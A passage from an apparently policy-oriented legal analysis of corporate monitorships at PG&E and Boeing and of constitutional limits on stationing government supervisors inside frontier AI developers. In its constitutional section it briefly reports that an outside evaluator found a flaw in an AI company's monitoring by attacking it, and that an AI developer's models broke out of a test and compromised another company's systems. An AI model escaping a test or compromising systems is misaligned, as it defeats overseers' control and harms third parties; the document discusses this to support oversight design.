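The appeals court's limit protected Apple from an open-ended search of its business, which was fair because Cote had ordered a review of policies and training. A similar order would be too narrow for an AI company. The monitor could check that the company had a policy on testing models and that employees knew it, but could not investigate whether they skipped the tests before a release. A court that wants a monitor to check actual conduct should say so in the original order, because the company will probably challenge any later expansion.

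### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, as Claims Journal's *PG&E’s Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022) recounts. The court placed PG&E on probation for five years from January 2017 and required it to hire a monitor.

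During those five years, PG&E's electrical equipment started some of the most destructive wildfires in California's history. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In 2020, while still on probation, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over that fire and paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, trivial for a company of its size.

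The monitor's team inspected power lines in the field and found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed. In his final report, in November 2021, the monitor raised alarms about the company's efforts to prevent wildfires, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. PG&E disagreed with parts of his assessment. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022) that the monitor and the company had each filed a critique of the other's closing report.

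Alsup, who supervised PG&E's five-year probation, wrote that the company had "gone on a crime spree" and would remain "a continuing menace to California". He blamed it for 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during that time. He said the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company, but added, "I must acknowledge failure". Capitol Weekly's *PG&E probation ends but judge offers harsh comments* reports that federal prosecutors did not ask him to extend the probation, and that he believed he could not do so on his own.

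The monitor's inspectors could report a tree leaning towards a power line, but they could not order a crew to cut it down or switch off the line. They had to rely on PG&E or Judge Alsup to act. Alsup added conditions to the probation, such as barring PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with the rules on clearing trees. But a judge with a full docket cannot manage a power grid's maintenance, and nobody could threaten to close a company that millions of people relied on for electricity.

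The conviction also concerned gas pipelines, while the later deaths came from fires that power lines started. Under Morford's policy, a monitor's duties should extend only to preventing a repeat of the original offence. This limit saves money, but a company that neglects one kind of safety may well neglect others. PG&E needed someone to examine how it maintained all its dangerous equipment.

Nobody knows how many fires PG&E would have started without a monitor. Drought made the forests easier to burn, and much of PG&E's equipment was already old when the probation began. The monitor may have prevented some deadly fires. But PG&E's case is strong evidence that on-site inspection of a physical hazard is not enough if the inspectors have to wait for someone else to act. Giving an on-site agent the authority to order a stop should be easier at an AI company than at a utility, because customers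 can wait for a new model but not for electricity.

### Do monitors reduce reoffending?

There is very little good evidence on whether monitored companies are less likely to break the law again. GAO's 2009 work dealt mostly with how the Justice Department chose and oversaw monitors. In a fuller report that December, GAO found that the department had no measures of whether its deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements were reducing corporate crime, and recommended that it develop some.

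Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, has written about monitorships for more than a decade. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), she argues that the public usually cannot tell whether a monitorship succeeded, because the results stay confidential, and that the authorities should report them. Her work is mainly legal and institutional analysis and does not estimate how much monitors reduce crime.

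Courts have made monitors' reports hard to obtain. In 2017 the appeals court that had ruled on Apple's monitor decided that a monitor's report on the bank HSBC could stay secret, even though the monitor wrote it under a deferred prosecution agreement filed in court. Secrecy may help monitors get candid answers, as it does bank examiners, but researchers do not need the full reports to learn whether monitorships work.

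Even with better data, simply comparing how often monitored and unmonitored companies reoffend would be misleading. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least, so monitored companies might reoffend more often even if the monitors helped. A good monitor also uncovers violations that would otherwise stay hidden, as ZTE's monitor did when it caught the company lying about discipline. A study that counted known violations would make such a monitor look ineffective.

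Researchers have partly solved this problem for banks by finding differences in supervision that had little to do with how risky each bank was. Changes in Justice Department policy could serve the same purpose. A company that settled with the Fraud Section in 2022 was more likely to get a monitor than a similar company that settled in 2023. But with only five monitorships in one year and none in the next, researchers would struggle to separate the monitors' effect from chance. The companies released in 2025 are a poor comparison group, because the department may have released those that had improved most.

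The department could make such research possible without publishing trade secrets. For every settlement, with or without a monitor, it could record the original offence, the state of the company's compliance programme and any violations in the following ten years. For monitored companies, it could add the monitor's cost, the number of recommendations the monitor made, and how many the company adopted, contested or ignored.

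## Boeing: federal inspectors on the factory floor and a monitor that never came

Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, have long worked in Boeing's factories, and prosecutors have twice settled with the company without adding a monitor. The inspectors can keep an unsafe aircraft from reaching an airline, which no monitor could do. In 2023 they still passed an airliner that was missing four bolts, because Boeing had no record that its workers had removed them.

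### Boeing employees who certify for the government

The FAA must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before American airlines can fly it, and each individual aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. The agency has never had enough staff to do all this work, so federal law lets it delegate. Boeing holds an authorisation under which some of its employees, called unit members, approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. With the FAA's permission, they can also issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing pays and manages these employees.

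Delegation lets the FAA save its own specialists for unfamiliar designs, and an engineer who has spent 20 years on Boeing's flight controls may spot a flaw that a government generalist would miss. But that engineer may have to tell the managers who control promotions that an aircraft is not ready. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

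The 737 MAX exposed this weakness. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down automatically. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test and that none had told the agency.

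Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after takeoff, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down.

The criminal case against Boeing concerned a decision the FAA had kept for itself. Its Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted the group to require only a computer course, because simulator training would have cost its customers much more. According to the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which Boeing has admitted, the company told the group in 2015 that MCAS could activate only in an extreme high-speed turn, then extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including takeoff and landing. In November 2016 one of its technical pilots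 discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two men then concealed the change from the group.

Other Boeing employees had told the FAA about it, but they told only the officials who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The group that set the training requirements was in a separate part of the agency and never learned what those officials knew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed in much the same way at Davis-Besse, where its inspectors had seen signs of the leak.

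Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each unit member, and supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work can face fines.

### Three years without a monitor

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and suspended the charge for three years under a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of those killed. It also promised a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

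Prosecutors did not require a monitor. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that others at Boeing had told part of the FAA about the change to MCAS. Boeing reported on its own progress instead.

The department had not consulted the families before signing. When Boeing appeared in court in January 2023, the families asked Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth to order a monitor. The department and Boeing opposed the request. O'Connor ruled the next month that the department had violated the families' right to confer, but that he had no authority to change the agreement.

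On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space of an unused emergency exit. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the written record that Boeing's rules required whenever someone removed an installed part, which triggers a new inspection.

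The Justice Department notified the court on 14 May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Its explanation, which Boeing has not adopted as its own, describes three problems in the factories:

- Boeing often did assembly work out of sequence, after discovering that an earlier step was incomplete or faulty. Its own assessments between 2021 and 2023 identified this as something that could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives still gave priority to keeping aircraft moving through the factories.
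- Employees repeatedly failed to record the removal of parts. The FAA had taken numerous formal and informal actions over this since 2019.
- Mechanics and inspectors "stamp" each step to affirm that they have completed it. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

Boeing relies on these records when it tells the FAA that an aircraft is airworthy. Poor record-keeping was therefore a fraud risk as well as a safety problem, which brought the factories under an agreement about lying to regulators.

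### A production cap and more inspectors

The FAA acted much faster than the prosecutors. The day after the blowout, it grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of door plug. On 24 January it let them return to service after inspections but barred Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX, which in practice capped output at 38 a month. It also sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and to Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits in the FAA's six-week review of 737 MAX production. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off and had put too much effort into auditing paperwork and too little into inspecting.

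At first the cap had little direct effect. Boeing slowed its production lines to improve quality, and a strike stopped them in autumn 2024, so output stayed below 38 a month until about mid-2025. After that, Boeing could not raise output further without the FAA's approval. This let the agency press for better work without closing a factory or disrupting airlines that already flew the aircraft.

The FAA also controlled airworthiness certificates. It had issued them itself for every new 737 MAX since 2019, including the Alaska Airlines plane, and for every new 787 since 2022. An inspector could have refused that plane's certificate, but the bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall, and there was no removal record to prompt anyone to look.

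The FAA began to relax its controls in 2025. It renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June. From 29 September it let Boeing issue some 737 MAX and 787 certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month after reviewing Boeing's production lines. Alternating weeks was a sensible way to return authority gradually, because it let the FAA compare the aircraft Boeing certified with those its own inspectors certified. It also freed inspectors to spend more time watching production.

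Two weeks before it announced the change to certificates, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, far less than the price of one aircraft, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the unit member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is correct, Boeing still had the problem that its 2016 survey had revealed.

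### The inspector general's audit

AVweb's *DOT To Audit FAA Oversight Of Boeing 737 And 787 Production* describes numerous complaints to Congress and others about production defects and pressure on Boeing's staff. After these complaints, the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the FAA's oversight. The inspector general's report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), called the FAA's processes "not effective".

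According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the auditors found that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit and did not design its audits to assess Boeing's production comprehensively. FlightGlobal's *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues* quotes their conclusion that the agency lacked the information to determine where the risks in Boeing's factories were. The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

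These findings make the extra inspectors less impressive. An inspector sent to the wrong workstation will not find the missing bolts, and more inspectors help only if someone uses their reports to decide where to look next. The FAA's own enforcement records had shown for years that Boeing employees failed to document removed parts. Accident investigators concluded in 2025 that the FAA's failure to deal with these repeated problems had contributed to the blowout. Meat inspectors at Boar's Head had similarly recorded repeated violations without anyone acting on the pattern.

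### The rejected monitor

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years' probation and accept a monitor. The US Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) gave Boeing less influence over the choice of monitor than a company usually has. The department would advertise the post and pick six qualified candidates. Boeing could strike one, and the department would choose from the rest.

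Many of the families objected. They argued that the department had already overseen Boeing for three years without getting it to comply, so the court should choose the monitor and receive the reports. Prosecutors defended their record of managing monitors. At a hearing in October, they told O'Connor that they could not have obtained a better deal, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024).

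O'Connor rejected the agreement on 5 December 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024) gives two reasons, both about the monitor. The department had promised to choose the monitor in keeping with its "commitment to diversity and inclusion", which he concluded would require it to consider race. He also objected that the agreement gave the court too small a role. Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire a monitor, but not if it ignored the monitor's recommendations.

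The second objection mattered more for safety, because a judge who can punish a company for ignoring its monitor gives the monitor some leverage. PG&E's probation showed how limited that leverage can be, though. The parties could have met the first objection by deleting a sentence. But the administration changed in January 2025, and the department's new leaders were sceptical of monitors. Boeing ended up with no monitor, although O'Connor had wanted a more independent one.

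### A consultant chosen by Boeing

On 29 May 2025, less than a month before the trial was due to start, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. The company agreed to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the families, and to invest $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. The department put the total at more than $1.1 billion, but about two-fifths of that was for Boeing's own programmes, and spending since July 2024 counted towards that share.

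In place of a monitor, Boeing would hire an "independent compliance consultant". The two roles differed in more than name.

| | Monitor in the rejected 2024 plea | Consultant in the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The department, after Boeing strikes one of six candidates | Boeing, with the department's approval |
| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Document access | All records, facilities and employees relevant to the task, though Boeing could claim legal privilege | No general right of access, but must report unjustified withholding |
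| Recommendations | Boeing must adopt them or propose an alternative, and the department may hold a refusal against it | Boeing decides, but must give the department its reasons |
| Publication | A summary of each report, filed in court | Confidential unless the parties agree or the department decides otherwise |

The 2024 version followed the department's 2008 policy in treating a risk to public health or safety as a reason to report conduct straight to prosecutors instead of to Boeing. The 2025 version kept other reasons but dropped this one, a strange omission for a company whose aircraft had killed 346 people. The consultant can still inform prosecutors at any time, and must do so if the conduct may be a crime.

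### The families' case and the government's defence

The department asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Some families supported the settlement, while others wanted a trial. The objectors argued that Boeing would escape independent monitoring, that the payments let it buy its way out of a conviction, and that the department had bypassed the judge. The settlement was already in force when the department filed its motion, and it barred prosecutors from pursuing the case even if O'Connor denied the motion.

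The government replied that the settlement secured money and reforms immediately, while a trial might have ended in acquittal. A jury had already acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots. ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case* reports that prosecutors also said they had no evidence that Boeing's deception played a role in the crashes. O'Connor, however, had ruled in 2022 that the deception directly harmed those who died. On the monitor, the department cited Boeing's progress and the FAA's promise of continued "enhanced oversight".

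O'Connor found much of this unconvincing. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the risk of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He noted that the department had insisted a year earlier that Boeing could not reform itself without a monitor, but now trusted the company to choose a consultant. He concluded that the settlement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

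O'Connor dismissed the charge anyway, on 6 November 2025. A judge has broad discretion to reject a plea agreement like the one Boeing signed in 2024. But when prosecutors want to drop a case, binding precedent lets the judge refuse only in extreme circumstances, such as bribery or another clear betrayal of the public interest. By switching from a plea agreement to a request for dismissal, the department had also removed most of O'Connor's power to insist on a monitor.

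O'Connor was right about the confession, and the government also had weak grounds for relying on the FAA. The inspector general had found the agency's oversight ineffective only seven months before the settlement. Within five months of the settlement's signing, the FAA had begun to return certification work to Boeing and had raised the production cap. Boeing's progress may have justified both steps, but they loosened the close supervision that prosecutors had treated as a reason to do without a monitor.

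The families asked the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, to intervene, and it refused on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the department had properly consulted the families about the 2025 settlement, and that victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The judges declined to consider the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. The same court had called an earlier challenge to that agreement premature in 2023, as the families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The families then asked the full court to hear the case, but it refused, as Curley reported in May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

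The settlement runs until at least late May 2027 unless the department ends it early. If Boeing breaches it, prosecutors can file the charge again. Boeing has less reason to fear this than ZTE has to fear losing its $400 million in escrow, because the department has already declared Boeing in breach once and then dropped the case.

Some families have won money and a public admission in civil court, but neither their cases nor a shareholder suit puts anyone inside Boeing. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, the lead petitioner in the appeal, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in court for the Ethiopian crash in August 2026. In July, an appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over safety claims Boeing made before the blowout, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action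 stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

### Stopping an aircraft and reading the files

The FAA can refuse a certificate to an individual aircraft, limit how many Boeing builds, or ground every aircraft of a type. The monitor in the 2024 plea agreement could have done none of this. Boeing would not have had to follow a disputed recommendation while the Justice Department considered it.

But a monitor appointed in 2021 could have spent three years reading Boeing's own findings about its factories. The assessments of out-of-sequence work and the hundreds of reports about stamping were directly relevant to whether Boeing was giving the FAA false information. A monitor could have compared the stamps with the work on a sample of aircraft, or asked why the compliance department took no part in the safety assessments. The Justice Department described these failures only after the blowout.

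FAA inspectors also have a legal right to examine Boeing's quality system and production records. They probably missed the pattern more because the agency did not compare those records with one another than because the law denied them access. A monitor would have asked whether employees told the truth about the parts and procedures that inspectors checked.

A monitor might well have failed to prevent the blowout. The 2024 plea barred the monitor from reviewing Boeing's manufacturing decisions, and one appointed in 2021 would probably have worked under a similar limit. A monitor who was a fraud lawyer might have treated missing removal records as a training problem. The monitor would also have reported to prosecutors, who could not hold back an aircraft.

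Boeing needed oversight from someone with access to its internal files and the authority to act on them. The FAA could require the company to forward every internal report of a false stamp or a missing record of a part's removal within a day, and withhold the aircraft's certificate until an inspector had checked the work. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to reports that employees had skipped or falsified a safety test, and delay the model's release until someone repeated the test.

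## What the Constitution allows

Boeing admits federal inspectors because it cannot deliver an aircraft without the FAA's certificates, and ZTE accepted a coordinator to get its American suppliers back. A frontier developer with no licence and no conviction has made no such bargain. If a law ordered it to give officials a desk and an account on its systems, it could challenge the order under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Both amendments bind state and federal governments. They would probably also cover private evaluators whom a state assigned, because they would be acting for the state, but not those whom the company invited.

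### Warrants for ordinary businesses

In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. The inspector did not, because a 1970 law authorised these inspections without one.

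In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, partly because colonial merchants' anger at British customs searches had helped to inspire the amendment. The government pointed out that Barlow's employees already worked in the area and were free to report hazards. The majority replied that an inspector is not an employee and, without a warrant, has no more right to enter than a member of the public. An official with "employee-like" access to an AI company would therefore need a warrant, the company's consent or an exception to the warrant requirement.

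The warrant is easy to get because the agency does not have to suspect a violation. It can instead show that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, based for example on where workers are concentrated and how often the agency wants to inspect each area. It can also apply without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. The agency's rules let inspectors review any records directly related to an inspection, but the Court's majority rejected the government's claim that they could do this without a warrant.

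An agency could use such warrants to inspect a frontier developer if a statute authorised it. But a warrant normally covers one inspection with a defined scope, and no court has decided whether a judge could authorise a team to stay in an AI company for a year. A warrant broad enough to cover a year of supervision might also do little to limit what the team examines.

### Mines and junkyards

The Court had already made an exception for "closely regulated" industries. It allowed warrantless inspections of liquor and gun dealers, reasoning that people who enter those businesses know the government will watch them closely. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it extended the exception to mines. An inspector had been at a Wisconsin quarry for about an hour, checking whether the company had corrected 25 earlier violations, when its president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let him continue without a warrant.

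Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, emphasised how predictable the inspections were. The law required at least four a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, and owners could read the safety standards in advance. Inspectors could not force their way in if an owner refused entry. The government had to seek a federal court order, and the owner could ask the court to protect trade secrets.

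Quarries had come under federal safety regulation only in 1966, and Dewey's company argued that the exception required a longer history of regulation. Marshall thought this would lead to absurd results, because the government could then never inspect a new industry without a warrant, however dangerous the industry was. He gave nuclear power as an example. This passage is especially useful to supporters of AI supervision. Justice Potter Stewart warned in dissent that Congress could now define any industry as dangerous, regulate it heavily and remove its protection against warrantless searches.

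*New York v. Burger* (1987) tested how far the exception went. Five plainclothes police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from vehicles in the yard, found that some were stolen and arrested him. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for a warrantless inspection in a closely regulated industry:

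1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will take place and what they cover, and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York met these conditions because junkyards were a major market for stolen cars, and stolen parts could pass through before an inspector obtained a warrant. Officers could come only during business hours and examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered. The law did not limit the number of visits, and the Court accepted that frequent inspections may be necessary. This helps the case for a daily presence, although the law allowed officers to visit junkyards, not to be stationed there.

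Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that New York barely regulated junkyards. Owners had to register, pay a fee, keep records and allow inspections, much like many other businesses in the city. He added that treating the inspections themselves as proof that the industry was closely regulated would be "obvious bootstrapping". An AI law that did little except authorise inspections would face the same objection.

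### Hotels and inherent danger

Los Angeles required hotels to keep registers of their guests and show them to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and face up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

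The Court suggested an easy remedy. A police officer could issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that does not require suspicion of a violation. An owner who objected could ask an administrative judge to cancel it, and if the police reasonably feared tampering, they could guard the register until the hearing. Officers could still get a warrant without telling the hotel.

The city argued that it did not need any of this because hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Unlike hotels, these posed a clear and significant risk to the public by their nature. Ordinary licences, taxes and sanitary rules did not make an industry closely regulated, she added, because then almost any business would qualify. For this point she cited a brief by Google,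 which is now a frontier AI developer and could make the same argument for itself.

The rule would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated, partly because the police could choose which hotels to search and when. Rory Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* observes that the decision appears to narrow the exception. But the four industries are probably not a complete list, since they do not include nuclear power, Marshall's example in *Dewey*.

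### Demands for documents

The government has more freedom to demand documents than to enter a building. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered 20 salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had reported that they were complying. About four years later, the commission had no evidence of a violation but demanded detailed new reports, which two of the companies refused to provide.

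The Supreme Court ruled for the commission. Justice Robert Jackson compared its power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. Even a demand prompted only by "official curiosity" could be lawful. It is enough that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court said a company that finds a demand excessive should first ask the agency to change it.

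A corporation also cannot withhold its records because they would incriminate it. The Supreme Court held in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) that its officers cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold those records either. An AI engineer could refuse to answer questions if the answers might be personally incriminating, but the company would still have to hand over the engineer's incident report. The company could still withhold legal advice, but it would not have the statute that lets banks share such advice with their supervisors without waiving privilege.

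With suitable legislation, an agency could probably require a frontier developer to deliver its safety test results, incident reports and specified logs every week. This is the most secure legal basis for continuous supervision, and it does not require a licence, a conviction or an official stationed at the company. But the company would search its own files and decide what matched the request, and officials would receive only what it had recorded. For example, Anthropic could not have reported the flaw in its monitoring that METR found by attacking the system, because Anthropic did not know about it.

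An account on the company's systems would let officials read files themselves, but it is harder to defend as a document demand because the company could not object before they opened a file. No court has decided whether such a standing account is more like a subpoena or a search. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by giving officials immediate access to listed categories of records, while letting the company seal a file and ask a judge to rule on it within a few days. Officials would still see that the file existed, and the company would have to preserve it.

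### Trade secrets

Supervisors at a frontier developer might see its training methods, unreleased research and security arrangements. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them or lets competitors benefit from them.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides for sale. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From 1978, the law stated that the agency could disclose much of the health and safety data and, within limits, use it to assess competitors' products, so a company that applied for registration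 from then on had accepted those terms.

An official who reads an AI company's secret and keeps it confidential does not destroy the secret's value, so reading alone would probably not be a taking. The risk comes from disclosure, for example if an agency publishes a training method in a safety report or teaches one developer a technique it learned from another. A statute should therefore state from the start what officials may disclose, to whom and for what purpose.

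Such a warning would protect the government less against a company that had not applied for anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had to give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court refused to treat ordinary sales as a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A frontier developer would argue that selling access to a model is an ordinary business, and the government would argue that the model is dangerous, as a pesticide is.

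### Is a permanent desk a taking?

California once let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the growers' property, even though the organisers could come for only three hours a day on 120 days a year (opinion quoted in *Well, you really can say keep out in California*, 2021). CalChamber's *Law Giving Unions Access to Private Property Ruled Unconstitutional* (2021) explains that, on the Court's reasoning, denying an owner the right to exclude people for 364 days can be a taking, just as denying it for 365 can.

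A desk that government officials occupy every working day is a greater physical intrusion. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court held that even a small cable television installation on a building was a taking because it was permanent. An AI company could argue that a reserved office is also a taking.

In *Cedar Point* the Court said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, because the government can require access in return for certain benefits. Amy Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave permits and licences as examples of such benefits. The access must be reasonably connected to the benefit, as the law-firm note *Supreme Court Decision in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid May Provide Businesses* explains. An office for a nuclear inspector easily meets this requirement,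 because the inspector checks whether the plant follows the terms of its licence.

A frontier developer without a licence falls outside the clearest version of this exception. Justice Stephen Breyer worried in his dissent that the ruling could threaten many inspection programmes, from food to preschools, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. But the majority noted that the union's visits had nothing to do with any risk the farms posed to the public. A safety inspector's visits would address such a risk, so a court might accept them even if the developer has no licence. No court has decided whether this reasoning applies to an AI company, or whether an inspector's account on a company's computers counts as a physical intrusion.

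The government could probably afford to lose the argument. The Fifth Amendment allows takings for public use if the government pays, and the fair price of one desk is small compared with the cost of the officials who use it. Disclosing a valuable trade secret could cost the government far more.

### Consent without a conviction

A settlement is the simplest legal basis for an on-site agent, because a company can waive its objections, as ZTE did. *Morton Salt* also lets an agency keep checking a company after an earlier violation, even without evidence of a new one.

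A developer with a clean record has no case to settle, so the government can only ask it to host officials. The government could offer a contract that gives the company government business in return. A contract would bind the company more firmly than an informal invitation, which the company could withdraw after an unwelcome finding. But a developer that did not want the business could refuse, and that developer might be the one that most needed supervision. If officials threatened a company with unrelated penalties until it agreed, a court might not treat its consent as voluntary.

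### A licence for frontier models

Congress or a state could require companies to get a licence to train or release the most capable models, and make access for officials a condition of the licence. The developer would know the terms before it started its next model. The Court justified inspections of gun dealers on the same ground, and the condition fits the reasoning about permits in *Cedar Point*.

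The companies' best reply comes from Stewart's dissent in *Dewey*. He argued that owners cannot be said to consent to restrictions the government imposes after they have entered a business. Today's frontier developers built their companies without a licence, and they would have to accept officials or stop their main work. *Horne* gives them some support, because the Court would not let the government treat permission to carry on an ordinary trade as a favour.

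The government would have a stronger case if the licence imposed real safety requirements, such as testing a model before using it internally or securing its weights, and officials needed access to check compliance. After *Patel*, a registration form and a fee would not be enough to make the industry closely regulated. A developer might also challenge a licence to release a model by arguing that publishing a model is protected speech. No court has ruled on a licence for frontier AI.

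### A statute without a licence

Congress or a state could also require every developer above a certain size to admit supervisors, and defend the law under the exception for closely regulated industries. The government could argue that frontier AI is dangerous by its nature, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems without any outsider misusing them. Under *Dewey*, the industry's youth would not by itself defeat this argument. Warrants would also work poorly here, because internal models and their permissions can change while an agency applies for one.

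The companies could reply that most uses of AI are harmless. The majority in *Patel* said that almost any business can be used for crime, and that this did not make hotels inherently dangerous. The government still has the better argument about danger, at least for models that can attack computer systems on their own. The companies are on firmer ground about existing regulation, because current AI laws rely mainly on self-reporting and audits. A court might object that the government was using the new inspections themselves to show that the industry is closely regulated. A legislature would have to answer that objection by setting detailed safety standards in the same law.

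The limit on inspectors' discretion in *Burger* is the hardest condition to meet, because supervisors are useful partly for their freedom to choose what to examine. In *Barlow's* and *Patel*, the Court worried especially about officials who could choose which business to search and when. A law that put a team in every company above a spending threshold would remove that choice. It could also restrict the team to safety tests, incidents, security and the internal use of models, and exclude personnel files and commercial negotiations. Supervisors would still decide which test or incident to investigate. Such a law might satisfy the Court, but the Court has never ruled on permanent inspectors in an industry that does not require a licence.

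A state law would also have to satisfy the state's own constitution. New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under its state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), five years after the U.S. Supreme Court accepted it in a case from the same state. Whether federal law overrides a state's AI rules is a separate question.

Legislators can prepare for a court to decide that the exception doesn't apply. The law could require a company that refuses access to preserve the records, and require the agency to ask a judge for an order, with no penalty until the judge has ruled. This would give the company the review that *Patel* requires, but it would delay supervisors by days when they may need an answer in hours. The law should therefore let them act immediately in an emergency, under the Fourth Amendment's existing exception for emergencies.

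## Proposals to put state supervisors in AI companies

A company that has broken no law is easiest to supervise if it needs the government's permission for something. Wills bases the most developed proposal for AI on this principle. A statute would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Other writers propose sending foreign inspectors or private evaluators instead of officials.

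### Permission to train in exchange for access

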